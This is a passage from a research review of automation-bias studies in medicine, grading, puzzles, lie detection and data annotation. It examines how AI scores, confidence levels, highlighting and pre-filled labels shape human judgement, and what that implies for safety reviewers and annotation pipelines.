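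Experience may protect least against omission errors. The readers in the eye-tracking study worked in breast screening, yet they missed many more cancers when the AI failed to flag them. Experts can examine and reject a false mark, but nothing prompts them to check an area the AI left unmarked. This contrast comes from separate studies of different tasks, so it remains a hypothesis. If it holds for red-team review, using experts would help more with removing false alarms than with catching harmful outputs that an automated judge passed as safe.

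Experts may also gain less when the AI is right. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language-model diagnoses of rare blood diseases improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased outputs markedly reduced this improvement.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* that experience can make clinicians too sceptical of software. Their 21 participants each read four real case files and decided whether to refer the children for an autism evaluation. For two of the files, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a decision. When the software was wrong, trainees were never right. Fully trained clinicians were right 66.7% of the time when the software was wrong and 56.3% of the time when it was right.

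These percentages are weak evidence because the trainees' 0% comes from four decisions and the trained clinicians' 66.7% from six, all about the same two children. The researchers had also accidentally left a sentence in one child's file stating that the child had autism, yet both of the trained clinicians who read that file without the software still got the diagnosis wrong. Across all the files, participants were right in 57.1% of 42 decisions with the software and 66.7% of 42 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

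*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were unaltered for one group and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

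The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores are averages over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

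The trial can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. It also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because the comparison group received good advice. In another trial Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians seem to have relied too little on the model, but the trial did not measure the cause, and poor prompts may have kept some of them from getting its best answers.

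In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If the same is true of safety reviewers, showing them a colleague's verdict instead of an automated judge's score would not make their judgment independent.

### From planted errors to working hospitals

According to Sánchez, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of the systems in clinical use. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but each one could do more, because readers who rarely see the AI fail have more reason to trust it and less practice at catching its mistakes. Experiments with many planted errors can therefore overstate the total harm while understating the risk from any one error. The participants also knew that no patient would suffer from their decisions.

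Radiologists could also learn to doubt software's marks when a disease is rare, because most of those marks may be false. About 2% of people have a cerebral aneurysm, according to Kim and colleagues. Suppose that software marks 90% of people who have one and 10% of people who don't. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly mark 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and wrongly mark 98 of the other 980, so about 84% of its marks would be false.

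The software would leave the other 884 people unmarked, and only two of them would have an aneurysm. A radiologist who trusted the absence of a mark would be right 99.8% of the time and would seldom have reason to search harder. Readers get neither experience from a test set in which half the cases contain a false alarm. Reviewers could learn the same two habits from moderation queues with few violations, although this is an inference from the arithmetic.

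*Black Box Warning* cites a study from working clinics in which clinicians accepted incorrect automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

The best evidence on overall performance comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. If AI support had caused radiologists to miss many cancers, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, a difference that could be due to chance. AI-supported screening also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, with no loss of specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared).

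MASAI gives good reason to think that AI support can improve screening overall. But it doesn't show how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong, because the AI could have helped them find more cancers than they missed by relying on it too much. Not every system brings such gains. Regulators approved the first detection software for mammograms in 1998, but some studies found that it did not improve radiologists' accuracy, according to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*.

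Systems in use can also be much less accurate than the simulated one. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. They did not measure how clinicians responded to the model. Sánchez argues that clinicians could not have seen the problem themselves because they encounter alerts one patient at a time. Safety reviewers who see one item at a time would face the same difficulty unless someone measured the automated judge's errors for them.

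Using an AI for a long time may change how well people work without it. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy described by Sánchez, detection software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But at four Polish centres, the share of examinations without AI that found one fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the software came into routine use. That study compared the three months before the change with the three months after, so differences in the patients or the season could explain the fall. If the software did cause it, reviewers who have worked with displayed scores for months may label less accurately when they are hidden than they did before they ever saw any scores.

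## Percentages, confidence levels, colours and highlighting

In the clinical experiments, readers often received several pieces of information at once. A radiologist might see a mark on the image, a category and a percentage, and know that software had produced them, so the results can't show which of these influenced the reader. Other experiments keep the item the same and change one or two parts of the display. Their participants were teachers, puzzle solvers and members of the public, so applying their results to safety reviewers is an inference.

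### A percentage and red highlighting on one essay

Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese-language course paper on online education. Each teacher first saw a report from a fictitious detector called AcademicCheck, which put the paper's AI-generated content at either 7% or 87%. About half the teachers also saw four of the paper's sentences in red, with wording in the report that presented them as needing review. These sentences were formulaic but contained no obvious errors.

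| Report | Paper score (0–100) | Language (1–7) | Logical structure (1–7) | Likelihood of intervening (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no red | 73.3 | 5.73 | 4.49 | 3.40 |
| 7%, red | 71.9 | 5.19 | 4.37 | 3.72 |
| 87%, no red | 60.6 | 4.05 | 3.53 | 4.89 |
| 87%, red | 51.6 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 5.66 |

Without red highlighting, the higher percentage lowered the paper's score by 12.7 points. With the 7% report, red highlighting lowered it by 1.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two effects added up, the paper with both would have scored about 59. It scored 51.6, because red highlighting lowered the score by 9 points, rather than 1.4, when the percentage was high. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one element depends on the other.

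Du and colleagues suggest that the percentage makes teachers suspicious of the whole paper, and the red sentences then seem to confirm that suspicion. Teachers who expect an AI author may take "in conclusion" as a sign of AI, when they might otherwise read it as an ordinary phrase. The language rating was the exception to the general pattern, because red highlighting reliably lowered it even beside the 7% figure. That makes sense if highlighting mostly affects how people judge the words it covers.

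Some of the drop could be reasonable, since a teacher who believes that an AI wrote a paper has grounds to mark it down for originality and perhaps to lower the overall score. But the logical structure of a text doesn't depend on who wrote it, and the percentage alone lowered the structure rating by almost a point on a seven-point scale. The teachers' ratings of originality, language and structure were so closely correlated that they may all reflect one general impression. A score for AI authorship apparently changed ratings of other qualities, which suggests that an automated judge's "87% likely to be harmful" could also change how a red-team reviewer rates an output's realism or novelty, which the judge didn't score.

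The experiment used one paper and only percentages close to the extremes, so it can't show how a score of 40% or 60% would affect marks. Every teacher saw a report, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from 87% lowering the marks and how much from 7% raising them. Only 16 of the teachers had ever used a detector, and more experienced users might know how unreliable detectors are.

Du and colleagues also stress that they did not test colour alone, because the red sentences came with warning text. The text varied with both the percentage and the highlighting, so sterner wording in the 87% report might account for part of the interaction.

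The rules for removing unreliable responses are another weakness. Participants could be removed for an apparent contradiction, such as rating the paper highly while thinking that an AI had probably written it. Someone who answered that way could have been careless, or could have been a teacher whom the report hadn't swayed. Only 18 of 232 people were removed for any reason, too few to explain a gap of 12.7 points.

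### The same wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

The teachers in that experiment knew that the percentage came from software. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how much the source of a number matters. They showed each of 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece a student's exercise with a provisional mark of 5 out of 10, which they attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI grader.

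The mark was always wrong, but teachers could work out the right one by counting, because a list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct. The student deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was.

When the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair mark, compared with about 1.6 points when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. With the lenient mark, teachers were 1.9 points away under the colleague label and 1.8 under the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance.

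The provisional mark itself probably influenced teachers much more than its supposed source did. The mark was 3 points too low, and when teachers were told a colleague had given it, 1.4 points of that error remained. When they were told it came from an AI, about another tenth of the error remained. But no group marked the exercise without a provisional mark, and some teachers might have strayed from the checklist anyway, so we can't attribute all of the 1.4 points to anchoring. The label's small effect fits the earlier finding that wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

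Why the label mattered only for harsh marks is less clear. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers left the AI's harsh mark in place because they thought the AI was more competent. But teachers in their study rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, although the gap was smaller in the harsh one. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

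The label had a larger effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that an organisation can protect itself by choosing reviewers who are comfortable with AI.

A wrongly harsh mark resembles a false harm flag. If safety reviewers respond as these teachers did, they would correct a classifier's false flag slightly less fully than a colleague's. Removing the "AI-generated" label would then reduce anchoring a little, but most of it would remain as long as reviewers could see the verdict.

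### High, medium and low confidence

A confidence level is supposed to help people decide when to follow an AI and when to trust themselves. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's suggestion with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles.

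When right suggestions came with high confidence and wrong ones with low confidence, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the suggestion. When the researchers reversed the pairing, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

Fregosi and colleagues also calculated two indices of how often people wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the AI's suggestions. The first covers people who started with the right answer and received a wrong suggestion. It is 1 if they gave up their answer as often as they kept it, and lower if they usually kept it. It was 0.46 when the suggestion was worded with high confidence and 0.14 when it was worded with low confidence. The second covers people who started with a wrong answer and received a right suggestion, and is above 1 if they usually kept their answer. It was 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low confidence. Confident wording therefore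 led people to accept more of the AI's suggestions, including the wrong ones, while hesitant wording led them to reject more of the correct ones.

Participants tended to ignore any suggestion marked "low", and the right suggestions with unjustified confidence were the ones marked "low". This could explain the results without participants partly sensing when the AI's confidence was unjustified, as Fregosi and colleagues suspect they did. Differences in difficulty between puzzles may also have affected the results, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same advice.

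Accurate confidence levels don't guarantee better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted more of an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions overall. The AI was unsure about the same cases that people found hard, so when they rejected its answer, they had no better one to use. The paper also cites work in which an AI's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers. Reviewers who regularly learn whether an AI judge's verdicts were correct may therefore pay less attention to the confidence it displays.

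An AI's certainty can also make people more certain of themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and about 5.6 when it was not. The difference is small, but it matters to any organisation that sends only its reviewers' doubtful cases for a second look. One inference is that a confident wrong verdict from the AI could persuade a reviewer and also make them too sure of the decision to send the case on.

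The format of a confidence level may matter less than its accuracy. People in the Wikipedia experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did about equally well with exact and coarse scores, so replacing "82%" with "high" is unlikely to make much difference by itself.

### Confident accusations

A harm flag accuses someone of breaking a rule, and people may treat accusations differently from other advice. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, reported that people moved further away from an AI's accusation of lying as the AI's confidence rose. Their 373 participants read ten short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, some of which contained lies. Each account appeared beside a fictitious lie detector's verdict, shown on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, and participants gave their own verdict on an identical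 slider. The detector was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for others.

When the 89% detector leaned only slightly towards "lie", participants' ratings averaged 8 points closer to "truth" than the detector's on a 100-point scale. When it indicated a lie with high confidence, the gap was 26 points. With the 54% detector, the gap grew from 6 points to 40.

Distance from the AI is a misleading measure here, so this result does not show that confident accusations backfired. Someone who ignored the detector and always left the slider in the middle would be about 5 points from a hesitant accusation and 45 from a very confident one. Where participants ended up is more informative. The next table estimates this by adding their average distance to the midpoint of each range the detector used, on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true).

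| Detector's confidence that the account was a lie | Detector's rating | Participants' rating, 89% detector | Participants' rating, 54% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | 45 | 53 | 51 |
| Poorly confident | 35 | 47 | 51 |
| Moderately confident | 25 | 40 | 46 |
| Confident | 15 | 41 | 43 |
| Very confident | 5 | 31 | 44 |

As the accurate detector's rating fell by 40 points, participants' ratings fell by about 22. With the weak detector, they moved by only about 7 points. So people still moved towards confident accusations but discounted them, much as people in other experiments gave an AI's probability too little weight. This also removes most of the apparent conflict with the results for teachers, who gave lower marks after seeing 87%. Du and colleagues compared final marks, whereas Loconte and colleagues compared distances from the AI's rating.

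When the detector was good, discounting its verdicts made participants less accurate than they could have been. Given one true account and one false one, the 89% detector would rate the true one higher 90% of the time, but participants who saw its verdicts would do so only 76% of the time. Nobody judged the accounts without a detector, so the experiment doesn't show how much the accurate detector helped.

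Participants also resisted "lie" labels more than "truth" labels. When the accurate detector labelled an account a lie, they rated it an average of 17 points closer to "truth" than the detector did, but they moved only 3 points towards "lie" on accounts it labelled true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people may overrate their own ability to spot lies, and participants who thought humans were better than the AI departed from its ratings somewhat more. The researchers also suggest that people may presume honesty and hesitate to call someone a liar.

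*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) suggests that this resistance may not protect people from bad AI. Participants read game show transcripts and tried to separate truth from lies. When they relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing it was poor, they did worse than they would have alone. Their accuracy recovered once they learned how good the adviser was. Participants with the 54% detector knew its accuracy from the start, which may be why it influenced them so little.

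For harm flags, these results suggest that reviewers will move only part of the way towards a confident "harmful" verdict and will accept a confident "safe" verdict more readily. If so, a confident "safe" verdict is the more dangerous one to display, because a reviewer who accepts it when it is wrong lets the harm through. The inference is stronger for moderators, who judge what a person wrote, than for red-team reviewers, who judge a chatbot's output and have nobody to accuse unfairly. Moderators who work through a queue full of violations may also stop presuming innocence, which would weaken the inference.

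### Colour and marked passages

Experiments that change only colour provide little evidence that red has a strong effect of its own. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of colour experiments, covers studies in which people briefly saw red before an achievement test. In one experiment, people solved fewer anagrams after seeing red than after seeing green. But of the 50 results the review lists from these studies, 28 showed no effect and 7 were mixed.

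PsyPost's *Seeing red* describes an online experiment in which people chose fewer risky options when the questionnaire's headline was red instead of grey. Even if that result is reliable, it is hard to apply to moderation, because a cautious moderator might either remove a doubtful post to avoid harm or leave it up to avoid censoring someone.

*What Color Scheme is More Effective in Assisting Readers to Locate Information* (2024) tested how quickly people found information in colour-coded articles. Schemes that included red slowed them down and were the least popular, while schemes with yellow sped them up. Red may therefore be a poor colour for helping reviewers find suspect passages, although the experiment did not ask anyone to judge whether a passage was harmful.

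Reviewers may not agree on what a colour means. *Is a score enough?*, an article on severity scores in radiology, points out that a colour scheme from one culture may not carry over to another, and that about 8% of men of European descent have red-green colour blindness. It recommends including a colour legend and showing, beside each score, how often a reader who relied on it would be wrong. Both problems would also affect severity colours on red-team dashboards.

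Marking a passage or an image region tells the reader where to look, which colour alone does not do. These marks can mislead readers when the software fails, as with the mammogram software described earlier. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, studied systems that instead give a two-way recommendation about the image. They found that changing the recommendation also affected how well people detected cancers, so a message without marks can still influence readers.

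Highlighting can also change how much people trust a whole text. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants compared plain answers from a language model with versions that showed how likely each part was to be factual. They trusted the model more with all six designs than with plain text. Trust rose among people who had doubted the plain answer and fell among those who had trusted it. The highlights may have corrected both groups, but extreme first ratings also tend to become more moderate when people rate something again.

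### Explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) showed why it is difficult to use explanations to help people catch an AI's mistakes, as researchers had hoped to do for several years. Eighty online workers checked claims that other people had written to mislead. They were right 59% of the time with no help, 74% with a short explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict, and 73% with passages from Wikipedia. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages.

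When ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict, workers were right 87% of the time. When it reached the wrong one, they were right only 35% of the time, while workers who judged those same claims without help were right 49% of the time. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance, but workers did no better overall than with the passages alone. The experiment had no group that saw only a verdict, so it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's reasoning from that of its answer.

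*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation followed the AI's wrong answers as often as those who saw only the answer. On harder mazes, they followed wrong answers less often, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced over-reliance further, as did higher pay for correct answers.

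*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing an AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, while showing detailed reasoning did not immediately change how much they relied on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people reported relying on the AI to a similar degree whether they saw an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty or no explanation.

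Explanations in safety review should be judged by how quickly a reviewer can find out that they are wrong. Suppose an automated judge flags a 40-page agent transcript and cites the line in which the agent deletes a log file. A reviewer can check that line in seconds, whereas checking a fluent paragraph about the agent's "pattern of deceptive intent" would take almost as long as checking the whole transcript. But citing a line only helps when the judge flags something. When the judge passes a transcript as safe, no single line can prove the verdict right, so the reviewer still has to read the rest.

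## Pre-filled labels in data annotation

In *pre-annotation*, a model fills in the answer and a human annotator accepts or corrects it, whereas the scores and highlights described so far mostly appear beside the reviewer's own answer. Organisations pre-annotate training data because checking a label should take less time than producing one.

Suppose an annotator has to decide which of 20 policies a chatbot's answer violates. If the form is empty, they must read the answer, think through the policies and tick those that apply. If a model has already ticked "harassment", they can submit the form unchanged. They will change it only if they notice a problem, feel sure enough to overrule the model and think the correction is worth the work. Otherwise the model's label stays, and the dataset records it as a human decision even if the annotator barely looked.

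Survey researchers encountered this problem long before language models existed. When one person sorts survey answers into categories and a second person checks the result, the checker usually sees the first person's choice. Researchers call this dependent verification. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies earlier research on dependent verification to AI. That research suggests that checkers save effort, rely on rules of thumb, trust sources they like and assume suggestions have some logic behind them.

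### How suggestions changed the labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 crowd workers made over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, annotators read 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose whichever of 20 labels applied. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

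One group worked without suggestions. The other groups saw labels chosen by GPT-4 in a list headed "Suggested tags", in the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators chose | 40% | 81–87% |
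| GPT-4's labels that at least four of five annotators chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the annotators' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |

Annotators who saw the suggestions took longer than those who did not, but they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but their performance on simple test questions did not change significantly.

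The five annotators adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions, and each was most likely to agree with GPT-4 when its labels were already highlighted. Telling them the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The source of a provisional mark similarly mattered little to the Greek teachers.

The suggestions also changed how common each motive appeared to be in the conversations. Without them, annotators found four quotes in which someone based their vaccination decision on data, making data the rarest personal motive. With the plain list of suggestions, they found 19, and data tied for the second most common. A health department that read the second set of labels could reasonably have planned a different campaign.

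GPT-4 scored much higher when Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with those of people who had seen its suggestions than with those of people who had not. Its F1 score, which combines missed labels and false alarms, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 overall and from 0.20 to 0.76 for the label "Health Education & Support". Only the human labels differed between the two comparisons. The F1 score of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

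Organisations often take a majority vote to remove individual mistakes, but a vote gives little protection when everyone has seen the same suggestion. Suppose that 30% of annotators working alone would call a certain joke hateful. The chance that at least three out of five would do so is about 16%. If a model labels the joke hateful and half of the annotators copy its label, the share who choose "hateful" rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. The chance of a majority for "hateful" rises even more, from about 16% to about 76%, so the vote magnifies the model's influence.

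These results don't prove that the suggestions made the labels worse. An annotator who faces 20 options can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to check the annotators' labels against. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (an F1 of 0.62) than either did with the unaided annotators, but this may be because both models interpreted the labels differently from people or because the crowd workers were careless. Even if the suggestions improved the labels, those labels could no longer provide an independent test of GPT-4.

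### The cost of correcting a label

Beck and colleagues chose a task that, unlike the vaccine quotes, had agreed right answers, so that they could count mistakes. They asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports, for which experts had already established the right values. Each screen showed a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. ("Scope 3" covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors like those that language models make.

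The experiment varied three things at random:

- **Work:** some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.
- **First impressions:** the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- **Pay:** half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then checked the same seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Participants who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

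The extra work therefore made people more likely to accept a suggestion, but it did not make them less accurate overall. They may have accepted suggestions to avoid the effort of correcting them, or some may have realised that their objection was mistaken when they had to find the right figure. Beck and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest having different people judge and correct the labels, so that rejecting a label creates no extra work for the person judging it.

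Overall accuracy can hide such a shift. If a model labels 95% of items correctly, a team that never changes a label will be 95% accurate and miss every error. If a safety team makes annotators justify each change in writing, its accuracy could hold steady or improve while more harmful items pass as safe. This claim about safety teams is an inference, since the participants were checking emissions figures.

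The other two changes had no clear effect. Three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people noticeably more careful with the next seven. Dratsch and colleagues had opened their mammography experiment with ten correct suggestions to build trust, but given Beck and colleagues' result, it is unclear whether such a short run matters much. The bonus didn't improve accuracy. It was small and few people could win it, but many participants may also have lacked the knowledge to do better.

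The pattern of mistakes supports that last explanation. Participants caught 82% of typos such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's definitions, even though the definitions were on every screen. On another table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with emissions accounting, and only 21% accepted it. Mistakes in applying a rule could be just as hard to catch in safety annotation, where a plausible label can be based on a misreading of the policy.

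The strongest predictor of performance was what people thought of AI. A week before the task, some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Those with more negative views rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. This pattern remained after Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. However, fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and attitudes weren't assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their higher accuracy.

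The result may also depend on how often the suggestions were wrong, because scepticism is more useful when four out of seven are wrong. In an example with invented rates that follow the direction of the findings, sceptics reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones, while enthusiasts reject 10% and accept 45%. With four errors in seven, sceptics would be right 74% of the time and enthusiasts 70%. With one error in 20, enthusiasts would be right 88% of the time and sceptics about 80%. Sceptics would still catch more of the errors, so they would remain the better choice wherever a missed error does much more harm than a false correction.

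Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions. Their experiment therefore shows how the design of a checking task affects which errors remain, but not how many more or fewer mistakes people would have made reading the tables on their own.

### When annotators stop disagreeing

Two studies from 2026 examined whether pre-annotation makes annotators' labels more alike. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had people label social media comments about the housing market. The annotators recorded how much concern each comment expressed, which factors it linked to affordability, and what its author thought made matters better or worse. They labelled one dataset unaided, and then a second that a language model had already labelled.

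The same people agreed much more in the second round. They also used the labels in different proportions and combinations. The language model's labels did not show similar shifts, which makes it less likely that different or easier comments in the second round caused the changes. Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation eroded the annotators' individual perspectives.

Practice may account for part of the increase, because the pre-annotated round always came second. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective texts were and later rated 250 of them again. Their ratings correlated weakly the first time and at 0.68 the second time. Each annotator's second ratings were closer to the other's than to their own earlier ones. Annotators can converge for reasons other than a model's suggestions, so a two-round experiment needs a comparison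 group that works unaided both times.

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 volunteers each labelled ten videos, mostly surveillance-style footage, five with suggestions and five without. The researchers balanced which condition came first so that order would not bias the comparison. The volunteers marked where each event began and ended, named it and classified it as normal or abnormal. Six volunteers labelled each of the 30 videos.

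Unlike the crowd workers who labelled the vaccine quotes, these annotators saved time with suggestions. They averaged 146 seconds with them and 190 without, a 23% reduction. Marking events on an empty timeline is slow manual work, whereas choosing a label for a short quote takes little more effort than checking a suggested one.

Agreement between annotators rose modestly, from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the change seems to have come from the timing of events. The typical spread in annotators' end times for the same event fell from 2.1 seconds to 1.2. Their event names varied about as much as before, and their normal and abnormal classifications varied only slightly less.

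The annotators also edited most of the suggested segments, leaving only 24% unchanged. They changed the label of half and reversed about a third of the normal or abnormal classifications, but they never deleted a segment. They may have accepted the model's suggestions about where there was something to label, even while they disagreed about what it was.

Gutiérrez and colleagues also found that assisted and unassisted annotations were equally close to a consensus for each video. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they built the consensus from all six annotations, including the assisted ones. Any shift that the suggestions caused in the assisted annotations could therefore have shifted the consensus too.

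It's unclear why these annotators resisted suggestions so much more than the crowd workers did. The suggestions may have been worse, since they came from a fairly simple system that grouped similar frames. The task also required people to watch the whole video before starting, so they may have formed their own view first.

Suggestions can even increase the variety of labels annotators use. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, studied annotation with FrameNet, a large catalogue of the situations that words can describe. Annotators who worked with a language model's suggestions used a more diverse set of labels than those who worked alone, and covered a similar amount of text. Because FrameNet has so many labels, a suggestion may show annotators one they wouldn't have considered.

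### Why more agreement can mean less information

Organisations often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. This makes sense if every item has one right answer and annotators work independently, because they are then unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. If they have all seen the same suggestion, they may agree because they copied the same mistake.

Many safety labeling questions don't have one right answer. *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators* (2024) reports how often all annotators agreed on an item in four public datasets. The rate was 86% for abusive messages in conversations with chatbots, 69% for offensive posts about Brexit, 65% for misogyny and sexism in Arabic, and 42% in a general dataset of offensive language.

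Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from the text itself. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that crowd workers disagreed more on texts where language models' labels also differed from each other. A split vote can therefore be a sign that an item is ambiguous.

Disagreement can also expose a badly written rule. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, concluded that annotation guidelines must state whether annotators should label implicit opinions, explicit ones or both. If a model had pre-filled the labels, annotators might have followed them without anyone noticing that the guidelines didn't specify which opinions to label.

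Suppose 60% of annotators working alone would call a joke with a reclaimed slur hateful. A safety team asks five annotators about each post and sends any split vote to a policy specialist. Without seeing a model's label, all five would agree on such a joke about 9% of the time, so the specialist would see about 91% of them. If a model labels the joke hateful and the copying rate is 0.5, 80% of annotators would choose "hateful", and all five would agree about 33% of the time. The specialist would then miss about a third of these jokes, which would enter the dataset as clear cases of hate speech.

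Lost disagreement matters when annotators disagreed about, for example, whether a video shows a fight or rough play, but not when they disagreed about the exact second the fight ends. A single agreement score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

### From one model's suggestions to the next model's training data

Pre-annotation can create the same feedback loop as training a classifier on moderators' decisions. Annotators shift their labels towards a model's suggestions, and developers use those labels to test the model or to train its successor, which supplies the next suggestions.

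Schroeder and colleagues showed that a model's suggested labels changed the labels people chose and how common each label appeared to be, and raised the model's test score. They did not test the effect of training a model on those labels.

The evidence on training is less direct. Beck and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the way developers collect labels affects the performance of models trained on them, and that pre-annotation produces more systematic errors than unaided annotation. Systematic errors should do more harm in training, because a model can learn a consistent mistake as a rule, while scattered mistakes partly cancel out. Beck and colleagues argue that errors could grow from one generation of models to the next, but they did not test this, and none of these studies trained a new model on pre-annotated labels and then showed its suggestions to new annotators.

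A simple calculation shows when an error would survive. Let u be the share of annotators who would call a certain kind of joke hateful on their own, and c the copying rate. If the current model labels these jokes hateful, the share of annotators who do so becomes:

c + (1 − c) × u

If this is more than half, most of the labels in the new dataset will be "hateful". A new model that learns the majority view will then make the same mistake, and its suggestions will have the same effect on the next annotators. When u is below one half, this happens if:

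c > (0.5 − u) / (1 − u)

With u = 0.3, the error survives if the copying rate is above about 0.29. Below that, most annotators reject the label, and the next model learns to reject it too. The earlier estimates of the copying rate were about 0.39 for predictions of students' grades and between 0.37 and 0.60 for mammograms, so a rate above 0.29 is plausible. However, nobody appears to have measured the rate for safety annotation. A real model would also learn from other posts.

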